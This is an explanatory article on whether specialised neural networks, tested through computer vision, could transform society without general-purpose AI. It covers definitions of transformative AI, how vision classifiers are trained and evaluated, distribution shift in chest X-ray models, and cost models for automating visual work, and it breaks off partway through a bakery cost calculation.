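# Specialised neural networks as a route to transformative AI: the case of computer vision

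## What does the claim say, and what would count as transformative?

Specialised artificial intelligence (AI), also called narrow AI, is software that does one task or a small family of tasks, such as looking for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays or for cracks in welds. Most such programs today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers using examples until the network's answers are right often enough. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are also neural networks, but a single one handles many unrelated tasks. In computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video, companies have sold specialised networks for more than a decade.

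Some people hold that enough specialised networks, each good at one job, could by themselves change society as deeply as electricity did. A much stronger version of the claim compares the change to the industrial revolution. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the stronger view that specialised AIs working with each other and with people "could achieve almost anything for us", including new technologies and scientific advances. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can.) The essay's example of a useful narrow system is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. The essay also argues that narrow systems are easier to control, which is why some people want society to forgo general AI altogether.

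Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that even humans are truly general and argue that AI should aim for superhuman performance in specialised skills. But the intelligence they propose could learn to outdo people at anything important, which makes it much broader than a network that only reads X-rays.

The claim that transformative AI does not require AGI is also weaker than the claim that it does not require general-purpose models. A chatbot that drafts contracts and debugs programs is general-purpose, but it can still fall well short of AGI. Showing that great changes could arrive before AGI therefore leaves open whether general-purpose models would cause most of them. Much of what people cite in favour of specialised systems supports only the weaker claim.

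### How large a change

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a post that he wrote as his grant-making organisation prepared to make the risks of AI a priority. By transformative AI he means AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version. AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

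- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do, without help and for roughly what people would cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and is itself the main driver of such a transition.

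Transformative AI need not be a single system or a humanlike one. Karnofsky wanted the term to include AI that beats people in only a few domains. One of his examples was a leap in surveillance that came from cutting the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data. Much of that labour is looking at pictures. He thought that whether such a leap would qualify would depend on how it played out.

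The words "without help" set a demanding standard. A network that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist to check does not meet the description about wages, no matter how many hospitals buy it. Karnofsky stressed unaided work to clearly distinguish transformative AI from the systems of 2016, though he granted that scientists and AI together might make progress faster than AI alone.

Readers tend to underestimate the size of the change Karnofsky had in mind. Open Philanthropy, for which he wrote, later published a note to correct the impression that it meant something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution far exceeds the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars, and the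 second and third industrial revolutions. Historians usually place electrification in the second. The phrase "as deep as electricity or the industrial revolution" therefore covers two changes of very different size, and evidence that a technology would match electrification does not show that it would match the first industrial revolution.

### Three levels

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) noticed that writers used "transformative" for anything from a change in banking to a new stage of civilisation, and proposed three levels of transformation, each with a historical counterpart.

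| Level, in their terms | What changes | Historical counterpart | AI that might lead there, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One important domain, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons | Widespread AI surveillance; drone swarms |
| Transformative (a weaker sense than Karnofsky's) | Most important aspects of life and society, with a broad rise in productivity as a key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Systems that learn to make decisions from large stores of past data; scaled-up language models |
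| Radically transformative | All of the above, and the basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do most economically relevant tasks |

Their top level is what Karnofsky calls transformative AI. Their middle level, which they call "transformative", is better described as electricity-level change to avoid confusion.

On this account, nuclear weapons, electricity and the industrial revolution all brought about practically irreversible change. A change is irreversible if its effects last, if undoing it is impossible or extremely costly, and if it creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. Since nobody can be sure that a change could never be undone, it counts as practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources that exist once it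 has happened. Electricity meets this standard because removing it now would disrupt health care and trade and very probably cause catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons meet it because they change the incentives of great powers, which must take them into account before fighting one another.

Irreversibility alone is too weak a test of transformative change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, which is now almost impossible to replace even though many people think its layout is poor. Its adoption was hardly transformative, so they also consider breadth, meaning how many parts of life a change affects, and extremity, meaning how large the change is for its time. Nuclear weapons were less broad than electricity, which was very broad but did not by itself change long-run trends in income and health as the industrial revolution did.

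The standard is also awkward to apply to a young technology, whose effects may still be under way. One rough test is to imagine switching off every vision network tomorrow and ask what could not return to the way it was. A factory that could rehire its inspectors within a few months has not undergone a practically irreversible change, however much money the cameras save.

### A general technology made of specialised parts

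One of the two meanings of "general" in this debate comes from economics, where a general-purpose technology is one with many uses and wide spillovers. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, gave the idea its standard form. Such a technology performs a generic function that a large part of the economy can use, and it keeps improving. Its improvements make research more productive in the industries that use it, and those industries' inventions make further improvement of the technology worth paying for.

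The electric motor is their clearest case. A motor in a sewing machine only drives a needle, and a motor in a fan only moves air, but the function they share, "continuous rotary motion", is general. It was not obvious in advance that sewing, polishing or cutting could be turned into rotation. Engineers worked that out trade by trade as motors became cheaper and better. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in US manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930. Cheaper energy was only part of the gain. Steam engines had driven machines through belts and shafts, so factories had to group the machines around the engine. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could lay out the factory to suit the flow of work.

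Electronics followed the same pattern. A mechanical clock slows its movement with gears of many different sizes, while a digital clock uses a chain of identical switching circuits, each of which halves the speed. The same circuits work in a computer or a tape recorder. Using standard parts was often wasteful for any single job, but it prevailed because the parts became so cheap.

A general-purpose model, by contrast, is a single model that does many jobs. Computing power alone does not determine whether a model is general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU rules treat training above a certain amount of computation as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but a model above the line may not qualify if it lacks "significant generality", and one below it may qualify if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. A network trained by a company at vast expense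 to read only medical scans would be a specialised system.

A technology can be general while every product made with it is narrow, and deep learning, the method of training neural networks with many layers, is a plausible example. Its generic function would be something like prediction from examples. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, consider it highly general-purpose, unlike robots that engineers build for narrow tasks. In scientific papers and patents in AI from 1990 to 2015, they found that publications on machine learning shifted rapidly towards applications, particularly after 2009. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) tested whether deep learning is general-purpose using research papers from a large preprint archive. Deep learning's share of the work had grown since 2012 in virtually all of the 35 busiest computer science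 subjects, most visibly in those that deal with unstructured data, such as computer vision. Both studies measure what researchers write, which is only indirect evidence of what businesses use.

Bresnahan, who helped to define the concept of a general-purpose technology (GPT), is more reserved about AI. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, Bresnahan (2024) observes that the early commercial uses of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, and that comparable uses throughout the economy would bring a growth boom. But he thinks getting from those first successes to many sectors will take some new innovations. On this view, deep learning, at least in its early commercial form, had not yet become a general-purpose technology.

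A general-purpose model can also be the basis of a general-purpose technology. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) had people and a language model judge which tasks in US occupations large language models could affect. The tasks they identified spanned a wide range of occupations, and such pervasiveness is a key mark of a general-purpose technology. The study measured only potential effects, not total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets per unit of labour and capital combined. Still, its findings make large language models, as well as specialised systems, candidates for the role that electricity played.

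Neural networks differ from motors and circuits in a way that affects cost. A circuit that halves a signal's speed is the same in every device, so a manufacturer can make millions of copies. A trained network is good for the task in its training data. Cockburn and colleagues stress that each application of machine learning needs its own large, detailed data sets as well as the algorithm, which anyone may be free to use. Each trained network is therefore partly made to order, even though the method is standard. If gathering data for each new task stays expensive, deep learning could be general in principle and still spread slowly beyond the few tasks that justify the expense.

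### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place, the claim becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Specialised systems reach expert performance on valuable tasks.
2. Enough of those tasks are worth the cost of automating.
3. The effects add up across the economy, or they speed up research, or they permanently change one crucial domain.
4. So a transformation can come without general-purpose models.

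The premises need different kinds of evidence. Tests and trials can show whether a system performs at expert level, but whether automation pays depends on prices, wages and how much work one system can take over. A system could outperform every specialist in a hospital and still not be worth buying. The third premise concerns consequences, and the conclusion can be no stronger than the consequences shown. Evidence that cheap vision systems have permanently changed warfare would establish a narrowly transformative effect, but it would take a further argument to show change on anything like the scale of the industrial revolution.

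On one route, gains add up as thousands of networks each take over a slice of work and output per worker rises nearly everywhere. That would be a change on the scale of electricity, provided the gains last. *Generative AI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the lightbulb with the dynamo. Lightbulbs raised productivity growth while people were adopting them, but the effect faded once the market was full. The dynamo led to one further innovation after another, so growth stayed higher for much longer. Specialised systems that each cut a cost once and then stopped improving would raise growth only temporarily, as lightbulbs did.

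A collection of specialised systems could in principle bring about change on the level of the industrial revolution, but it would have to cover most paid work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that radical transformation would probably grow out of systems that can perform the majority of economically relevant tasks. They allow that these could be many separate services, an idea they take from Eric Drexler, as well as a single human-level intelligence. Karnofsky's condition about half of the world's wages sets a similar threshold. Covering most paid work would include the many small and irregular tasks for which nobody has collected any data, where the expense of building a separate network for each task matters most.

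Research is the route with the largest potential effect. Some inventions are useful mainly because they make further inventions easier. The economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing" because the technique let breeders produce a suitable variety for each locality. Cockburn and colleagues give the example of optical lenses, which fits computer vision especially well. Lenses had a direct economic use in spectacles, but their use in microscopes and telescopes opened whole fields of inquiry and had much larger effects in the long run. Such a method can also be confined to one field. Genetically engineered laboratory mice, for example, profoundly changed biomedical research but had no obvious effect on energy or aerospace.

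How far specialised systems can take this route depends on how much of the research process they cover. Karnofsky's later essay *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* described AI that automates everything people do to advance science and technology. It could be one system or a collection, with some networks writing papers, others checking them for errors and "manager" systems allocating the work. He argued that something narrower than AGI would be enough. But the explosive growth he expected depends on people no longer being the limiting factor, and they still would be if AI performed only some of the steps. A tool that speeds up one step of research might transform one field, or add steadily to growth as electricity did. It would reach the top level only if the science it sped up happened to produce the next technology on the scale of steam power. Karnofsky's 2016 definition allows for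 that case.

The remaining route, permanent change in one crucial domain, leads by definition to the narrow level and is the easiest to achieve. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought in 2019 that wider use of existing AI, without further technical advances, might be enough, because mass surveillance could irreversibly change policing and the power of states, and drone swarms could do the same to armed conflict. They concede that the effects might spread well beyond one domain, as they would if surveillance made an authoritarian government impossible to remove or weapons set off a war between great powers. The change would then come as much from the political consequences as from the technology, so its size could not be estimated from how well a camera network performs.

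The conclusion that a transformation *can* come without general-purpose models might be true but of no practical interest if general-purpose models bring the same change sooner. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), which uses "transformative" more loosely than Karnofsky does, considers which large changes might arrive before AGI, including faster growth, faster science, new ways for people to find information and make decisions, and shifts in military and political power. It contrasts these with a path on which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads abruptly to extremely advanced systems. Forethought finds the case for betting on that path weak, since technology seldom advances in large jumps and today's systems already seem close to the kinds that could power important changes. This is a reason to expect a good deal of change before AGI, but a weaker reason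 to expect specialised systems to cause it, because the systems Forethought has in mind include general-purpose ones.

### Computer vision as the test case

Computer vision is about as fair a test of the argument as any single field could be. Deep learning took hold there early, after a landmark paper in 2012, and for most of the time since, vision products have used networks built for one task or a few related ones. The field therefore has a track record as well as forecasts. Seeing is part of work in hospitals, factories, laboratories, vehicles and armies, so every route in the third premise has had a chance to operate. Vision also suits specialised networks because cameras are cheap, images are plentiful, and for many tasks people can agree on the right answer and label examples. If specialised networks have struggled to cover their costs here, they are unlikely to do better where data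 are scarce and answers are disputed.

However, fourteen years is a short time for this kind of test. Electric motors took about three decades to spread through American factories, and the largest gains came from rebuilding the factories. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that a general-purpose technology often raises productivity only after many complementary inventions have appeared. A small effect by 2026 could therefore still grow into a large one.

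However, they had modest expectations for vision. Most practical AI at the time relied on supervised learning, in which a network learns to recognise patterns from labelled examples, and nearly all commercial vision systems worked this way. They named two candidates for electricity-level change. One was systems that learn to make decisions from stored data, which they expected to transform whole fields in ways that supervised learning alone would not. The other was scaled-up language models, which have since become the leading general-purpose models. They left open whether existing machine learning, used everywhere, might be enough for such change.

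The most serious limit of the test is that few jobs consist only of looking. An inspector who spots a faulty part also works out why the fault keeps appearing and gets somebody to fix the machine, and a vision network alone does neither. Progress in vision alone could not meet Karnofsky's condition about wages, so on the route where gains add up, computer vision could bring at most electricity-level change. Those who believe in specialised systems do not usually expect more of any one field. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that historians have found no single technology that caused a radical transformation by itself; such changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with other forces in society. They regard AI as a method that produces such a cluster, and computer vision is one member, along with language processing and robot learning. A disappointing record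 in vision would therefore weaken the case for the cluster without refuting it. Even if the record is good, specialised systems would still have to be shown to work in the other fields, and general-purpose models have largely displaced them in language.

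## How is a specialised vision system built, and what keeps it narrow?

A factory that wants a camera to pick out cracked steel brackets needs a classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Here the categories are "normal" and "defect". A hospital that wants to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal would build almost the same system.

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, has a red, a green and a blue brightness value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in a series of layers to produce a score for each category. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

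### Training on labelled examples

Most vision networks are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network, the design used in the 2012 breakthrough, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, and later layers combine edges into textures and shapes. Researchers adapted the transformer from language processing in about 2020. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and calculates how strongly each patch should influence the others.

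Few companies train either kind from nothing. Most download a pretrained network, one already trained on a large collection of pictures, often ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories. Researchers found early on that what a network learned from ImageNet transferred well to other visual tasks (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025, *DINOv3*). An edge detector, for example, is as useful for pictures of brackets as for pictures of dogs. The factory's engineers replace the network's last layer, which scores 1,000 categories, with one that scores two, and keep the rest.

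Next they need labelled examples, and the kind of label depends on the answer the factory wants. Classification gives one answer for the whole picture, so each training picture needs only a category. Detection puts a box around every crack, so people must draw boxes on the training pictures. Segmentation marks the exact pixels of each crack, which lets the factory measure its length, but somebody has to trace every crack in the training pictures by hand. According to *When More References Hurt* (2026), all three work well in steel inspection where such labels exist.

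Fine-tuning then adjusts the network's internal values, or weights, to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong its answers are. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss. For one picture, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct category. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. For every weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, thousands of times or more, each time on a small batch of pictures.

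The engineers keep two sets of labelled pictures out of training, a validation set for making choices during development and a test set for measuring the final result. Two photographs of the same bracket, one in training and one in the test, would make the network look better than it is. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two chest X-ray networks at three sites and divided their American test pictures by patient to avoid this problem.

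### What the machine's answers are worth

The trained network gives each bracket a probability of being defective, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the machine pulls the bracket off the line. Lowering this decision threshold catches more cracks and rejects more good brackets. Four measures describe the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of defective parts that the system flags.
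- Specificity is the share of good parts that it passes.
- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged parts that really are defective.
- Negative predictive value is the share of passed parts that really are good.

Take 100,000 brackets, of which 1,000 are cracked, and a system with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
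| Good | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 16%. The negative predictive value is 99.95%. Overall accuracy is 95%, lower than the 99% that a machine would achieve by passing every bracket.

The system raises so many false alarms because good brackets far outnumber cracked ones. If one bracket in ten were cracked, 68% of the same system's flags would be correct, but if one in a thousand were cracked, less than 2% would be. Specificity therefore matters most for rare conditions. With one crack per hundred brackets, specificity would have to rise to about 99% for half the flags to be correct.

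Whether 16% is good enough depends on how burdensome a second look is and how serious a miss would be. The factory's inspector now examines 5,900 brackets and finds 950 of the 1,000 cracks. Missing the other 50 is acceptable if the brackets will hold up shelves, but not if they will hold up an aircraft engine. When healthy people are screened, a false alarm can lead to another scan or a biopsy, and real systems produce many false alarms. Across the three sites that Chapagai and colleagues studied, between 47% and 66% of the findings that their networks flagged were wrong.

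Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defective case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A system with a high AUROC can still perform badly if its threshold is set in the wrong place.

Once the threshold is set, the network is deployed and its weights stop changing. Processing each picture takes a little computing time, more for a larger network. The system also still needs engineers. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, count monitoring, new data and retraining among the costs of keeping such a system in use.

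### Why accuracy gets dearer

More labelled pictures, longer training and a larger network all reduce the loss, but by less and less. Li and colleagues describe the pattern with a formula:

$$H = e^{k}\left(\frac{\alpha}{D^{a}} + \frac{\beta}{T^{b}} + \frac{\sigma}{M^{c}} + G\right)$$

*H* is the loss on new pictures, *D* the number of labelled pictures, *T* the number of pictures processed in training, counting repeats, and *M* the number of weights. The other letters are constants, which Li and colleagues estimated by experiment and which vary with the number of categories. Each fraction is a power law. For a task with two categories the exponent *b* is 0.40, so halving the training term takes 5.7 times as much training. Halving it again takes 32 times the original amount.

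To estimate the constants, they fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that compares patches within small windows of the picture, in 80 settings. They pretrained it on 500 random ImageNet categories and built the new tasks from the other 500. The settings combined different numbers of categories (2, 10, 100 and 500), five amounts of data (from 13 to 1,300 pictures per category) and four network sizes (from 7,300 to 87.8 million weights). The fitted formula explained 96% of the variation in held-out results.

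In their model, the share of visual work that a system replaces equals the share of uncertainty it removes, as measured by its loss. With two equally likely categories, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If workers normally bring that close to zero, a network that reaches 0.14 does about 80% of the job and leaves the rest to a person. Their results for two sizes of system were as follows.

| | Small system | Medium system |
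|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Pictures processed in training | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Weights | 250,000 | 5 million |
| Human visual work replaced, 2 categories | 80% | 91% |
| Human visual work replaced, 500 categories | 35% | 75% |

Training computation grows with the product of training length and network size, so the medium system needs about a hundred times as much as the small one. With that extra computation and four times as many labels, performance rises by only 11 percentage points on the simple task but by 40 on the hard task, because the small system still has much more room to improve there.

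These shares were calculated with the formula, without timing any workers. The link between uncertainty and working time rests mostly on psychology experiments about reaction times and reading, and an inspector who has to pick up a doubtful bracket anyway may save less time than the formula implies. The figures for two categories also extrapolate beyond the experiments, which used at most 2,600 pictures for tasks that simple. A more serious problem for inspection is the assumption that both categories are equally common. On a line where one bracket in a hundred is cracked, uncertainty starts at only 0.06, so a loss of 0.14 would be worse than giving every bracket a 1% chance of being cracked. The general pattern that good accuracy is cheap and near-perfect accuracy is expensive is better supported, since earlier scaling experiments in vision also found power laws.

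According to Li and colleagues, most vision tasks in the economy have fewer than ten categories, and most industrial ones are yes-or-no checks for something like a defect. But one job can bundle many such checks. A light-truck driver's vehicle inspection contains about 20, from the oil level to the washer fluid. If a system got each check right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 right on only 36% of trucks. To reach 95% for the whole inspection, each check would have to be 99.7% accurate, a level at which further gains are hard to achieve. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues expect many firms to settle for partial automation, with a person finishing the work.

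### What keeps the system narrow

The bracket classifier has two outputs, and their probabilities always add up to 1, so it scores even a photograph of a coffee cup as some mixture of "normal" and "defect". It may give either label to damage absent from the training pictures, such as rust. To add a "rust" category, the factory must collect rusty brackets, fine-tune again, choose a new threshold and repeat the test. An alternative is to store descriptions of small patches from parts that are known to be good, and flag any patch that resembles none of them. The method in *When More References Hurt* works like this and needs only a small, trusted set of normal examples. It can detect defects nobody foresaw, but doesn't identify what kind they are.

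The training pictures also limit the system. Distribution shift, as *Noise Injection* (2025) defines it, occurs when the data a system is used on differ systematically from the data it was trained on. In the factory, a new lamp or a different steel supplier might be enough to cause it. Hospitals differ in their scanners and in how they position patients and process images, and networks often use these differences as shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a network for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.770 on those that did not. Doctors insert the drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the network did best on patients whose condition was already known.

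Moving a system to a new hospital can also make its decision threshold unsuitable. Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The models could still rank cases. The convolutional network's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were probably more reliable. But the original thresholds no longer worked well. The convolutional network caught 42% of the X-rays with fluid in the lungs at its home hospital, but only about 1 of 121 at Stanford. For some other findings, sensitivity went up.

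*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the opposite, with sensitivity mostly holding up and specificity falling. The size of the loss depended more on the pair of data sets than on the network's design. A hospital that buys such a system therefore cannot tell in advance which kind of error will increase. Setting a new threshold on local X-rays would correct much of the problem that Chapagai and colleagues found, but it would not help a network that had become worse at ranking X-rays by likelihood of disease. *CARL-CXR* (2026) reports that AUROC, which measures this ranking, falls by 5 to 15 points out of 100 between two large American X-ray collections, depending on the condition. Reversing that loss takes retraining, and an updated clinical system often has to be validated again.

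Individual errors are also hard to spot. Many vendors and guidelines recommend heatmaps, which show which parts of a picture most influenced the answer, so that a doctor can notice when the network relied on the wrong area. Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps added almost nothing to error detection. The distance between a network's score and its threshold was more useful. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of the convolutional network's flags that were furthest from the threshold cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%.

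A vision network also works only from the image. A radiologist can look up whether the patient had surgery last week, and an inspector may remember that a machine was repaired that morning. Li and colleagues tried to account for this by estimating how much of each task is visual. Truck drivers, for example, also listen to the engine and feel the tyres. Cameras could pick out odd betting patterns and suspicious hand movements for a casino manager, but not whispered hints. Engineers can give a network extra information, such as the patient's age, but only in a form they chose beforehand.

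### How pretrained models cut the labelling bill

Pretraining on ordinary photographs already reduces the number of labelled images a system needs, and models from the past two years reduce it further. Meta released DINOv3 in August 2025. Its largest version has 7 billion weights and learned from pictures without human labels. Roughly speaking, the training program gives the network different crops of the same picture and adjusts the weights until its descriptions of them agree. Meta's researchers then compressed the result into smaller networks that a factory could run. Engineers can freeze all the pretrained weights and train only a small final part on their own task, which takes far fewer examples than adjusting millions of weights. In tests by Siméoni and colleagues, the frozen network outperformed specialised, fine-tuned systems at detecting everyday objects and segmenting scenes.

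Pretraining saves more labels on some tasks than on others. The network in *A100* (2026) was pretrained on 3 million farm pictures. It then learned to recognise 32 crops, with 99.9% accuracy when it had all the labels, for some 900,000 pictures, and 98.0% when it had 1% of them. Plant diseases were harder, and the same cut in labels lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 86.1%. A network of the same design pretrained on ImageNet did just as well with all the labels, but 2 to 3 points worse with 1%. Better pretraining therefore helps mainly where labels are scarce, as they usually are when a factory starts inspecting for a new defect.

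*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, loosened the limit of fixed categories. The model, Segment Anything Model 3, takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object in a picture or video, so users can name a category when they need it. Its vocabulary is open, but it is still specialised because it does one family of tasks, finding and outlining things. Meta trained it on 5.2 million pictures with 4 million different phrases. AI checkers, which Meta made by fine-tuning a general language model that can read images, roughly doubled the speed of labelling.

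On a collection of 13 varied detection tasks, SAM 3 scored 61.0 out of 100 with no examples and 71.8 after fine-tuning on ten examples. On a harder collection with many specialised subjects, the same fine-tuning raised the score from 15.2 to 36.5, which is still far too low for a factory to rely on. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), which announced a faster version, gives "platelet" as an example of a technical term that the model handles badly without fine-tuning on a few labelled pictures.

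People may not have to make some of those labels. Carion and colleagues left food and drink out of SAM 3's training, then had the model and the AI checkers label such pictures without human help. With enough of these automatic labels, the model matched a version trained on labels that people had helped to make. Food is an easy case, however, because a general model has been trained on many pictures of it but would be less likely to recognise a bad weld.

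Unusual images are still difficult. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found that DINOv3 was strong on chest X-rays but was no better than a standard convolutional network of a much older design on microscope slides of tissue. Even for chest X-rays, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) found that fully fine-tuned, medium-sized networks gave the best trade-off and that a much larger frozen one added little. Factory images may be easier. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) points to strong results from frozen networks in spotting abnormal parts, but leaves open how much adaptation other inspection tasks need. For scientific images, *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) proposes fine-tuning on the records that already come with the images, such as how they were taken, and reports gains over comparable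 methods in four fields.

Developers who start from a pretrained model still need to find out how much labelled data is enough. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) suggests that pretrained models may make it possible to predict, from a few labelled X-rays, how performance will improve as more are labelled. If so, a hospital could estimate the cost of labelling before paying for most of it.

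Testing is harder to shorten. If one bracket in a hundred is cracked, somebody has to check about 10,000 brackets to find 100 cracked ones. If the network then catches 95 of those, its true sensitivity could be from 89% to 98%. The Stanford set that Chapagai and colleagues used had 720 X-rays, of which 16 showed a collapsed lung. A site that wants to set its own threshold for a rare condition needs many more than 16 cases of it, even if training took little data.

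## How much paid work could vision systems take over at a profit?

A factory spends most of the money for a vision system before the system does any work. It has to pay for engineers, labels and test pictures whether the system will check a hundred brackets a day or a million. Whether the system pays for itself therefore depends on how much human inspection it can replace, as well as on its accuracy.

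Most research on AI and jobs measures exposure, the share of work that AI could technically do, whether or not using it would be profitable. *GPTs are GPTs* measured it for language models. Exposure is only an upper limit, and firms may automate far less. In 2024 Svanberg, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how much less they would automate in computer vision by comparing the cost of automating each visual task in the US economy with the pay of the people who do it. The later paper by Li and colleagues, the source of the accuracy formula in the previous section, is by largely the same team and revises the estimate.

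### From a list of tasks to a comparison of costs

Svanberg and colleagues started with O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into about 19,000 tasks. They searched it by hand for work that a vision system might do and ended with 420 tasks, 414 of them in non-farm businesses. They split tasks where only part of the work is visual. For example, they counted an ultrasound technician's work as exposed when it involved interpreting the images, but not operating the machine.

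The rules for choosing tasks affect everything that follows. They exclude driving vehicles and flying aircraft, because both need very complex equipment besides vision, and reading gauges, because a gauge can send its reading directly to a computer. They also exclude a costume attendant's task of checking how costumes look under the stage lights, because every production needs new criteria. The list therefore covers only existing, repetitive work for which a camera and a classifier might be enough, not everything vision might contribute to.

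The team next estimated how accurate each system would have to be. Through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, they recruited people who knew the occupations and asked them for the worst error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. Each task received nine answers on average, and the average accuracy required was 92%. Respondents also reported whether pictures of the work and records of its results already existed and, if not, how expensive they would be to collect. The team converted these answers into prices ranging from $0 to $31.25 per labelled picture. They estimated the number of categories in each task themselves, because respondents could not do so reliably.

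The cost of a system then has three parts:

- **Engineering** costs $1,765,000 for a six-month project and $242,840 a year for maintenance, whatever the task.
- **Data and training** costs depend on the accuracy required. In the formula that the team used, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many labelled pictures.
- **Running costs** are about 40 cents of computing for every hour of human work replaced, which is too little to matter.

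The engineering figures come from a single project, in which six IBM engineers, at $40,000 a month each, worked with four from the client. The project was meant to forecast demand from past data and did not involve images. Because engineering is a large part of the cost of automating many tasks, these figures are a weak basis for an estimate about the whole economy.

Finally, the model compares the cost of the system with the cost of the workers. Leaving aside data, training and running costs, a firm automates a task if

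$$B + \sum_{t=0}^{4}\frac{m}{1.05^{t}} \;<\; \sum_{t=0}^{4}\frac{1.449\,w\,v\,n}{1.05^{t}}$$

*B* is the cost of building the system and *m* the yearly cost of maintaining it. On the other side, *w* is the yearly wage, *v* the share of the job that the task takes up, and *n* the number of workers in the firm who do it. The factor 1.449 adds benefits and other costs that employers pay on top of wages. The sums run over five years, the assumed life of the system, and the 5% discount rate makes later costs and savings count for less. The shares of each job come from ratings of how important its tasks are, not from measurements of how long they take. If an assistant's two tasks were kneading dough, rated 5, and mixing it, rated 3, kneading would account for five eighths of the pay.

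The minimum viable scale is the amount of work at which a vision system costs the same as human workers. Above that scale, the system is cheaper.

Some 36% of jobs in US non-farm businesses include at least one exposed visual task, but only 8% include one that the employer would find worth automating. Exposed visual tasks account for 1.6% of all pay in these businesses, and those worth automating account for 0.4%, or 23% of the pay for exposed tasks.

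The 23% is a share of the pay for visual tasks, but it is easy to misread as a share of jobs. Stackpole, in *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*, an article for MIT's business school, reported that roughly three in four jobs might stay as they are for now, because automating them would be too difficult or too expensive. In the model, however, 92% of jobs contain no visual task worth automating, and in most of the other 8% the tasks worth automating are a small part of the job.

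### How many bakers would justify a camera?

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate minimum viable scale with a small bakery whose bakers check, among other duties, that ingredients have not spoiled. A camera and a trained network could in principle do this. Checking quality makes up about 6% of a baker's work, so a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, spends about $14,000 a year on this task. Maintenance of the vision system alone would cost 17 times as much.

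The paper does not calculate how large a bakery would have to be, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The illustrative calculation below counts only engineering costs, so the true threshold would be somewhat higher.

1. Five yearly payments of one dollar, discounted at 5%, are worth $4.546 today.
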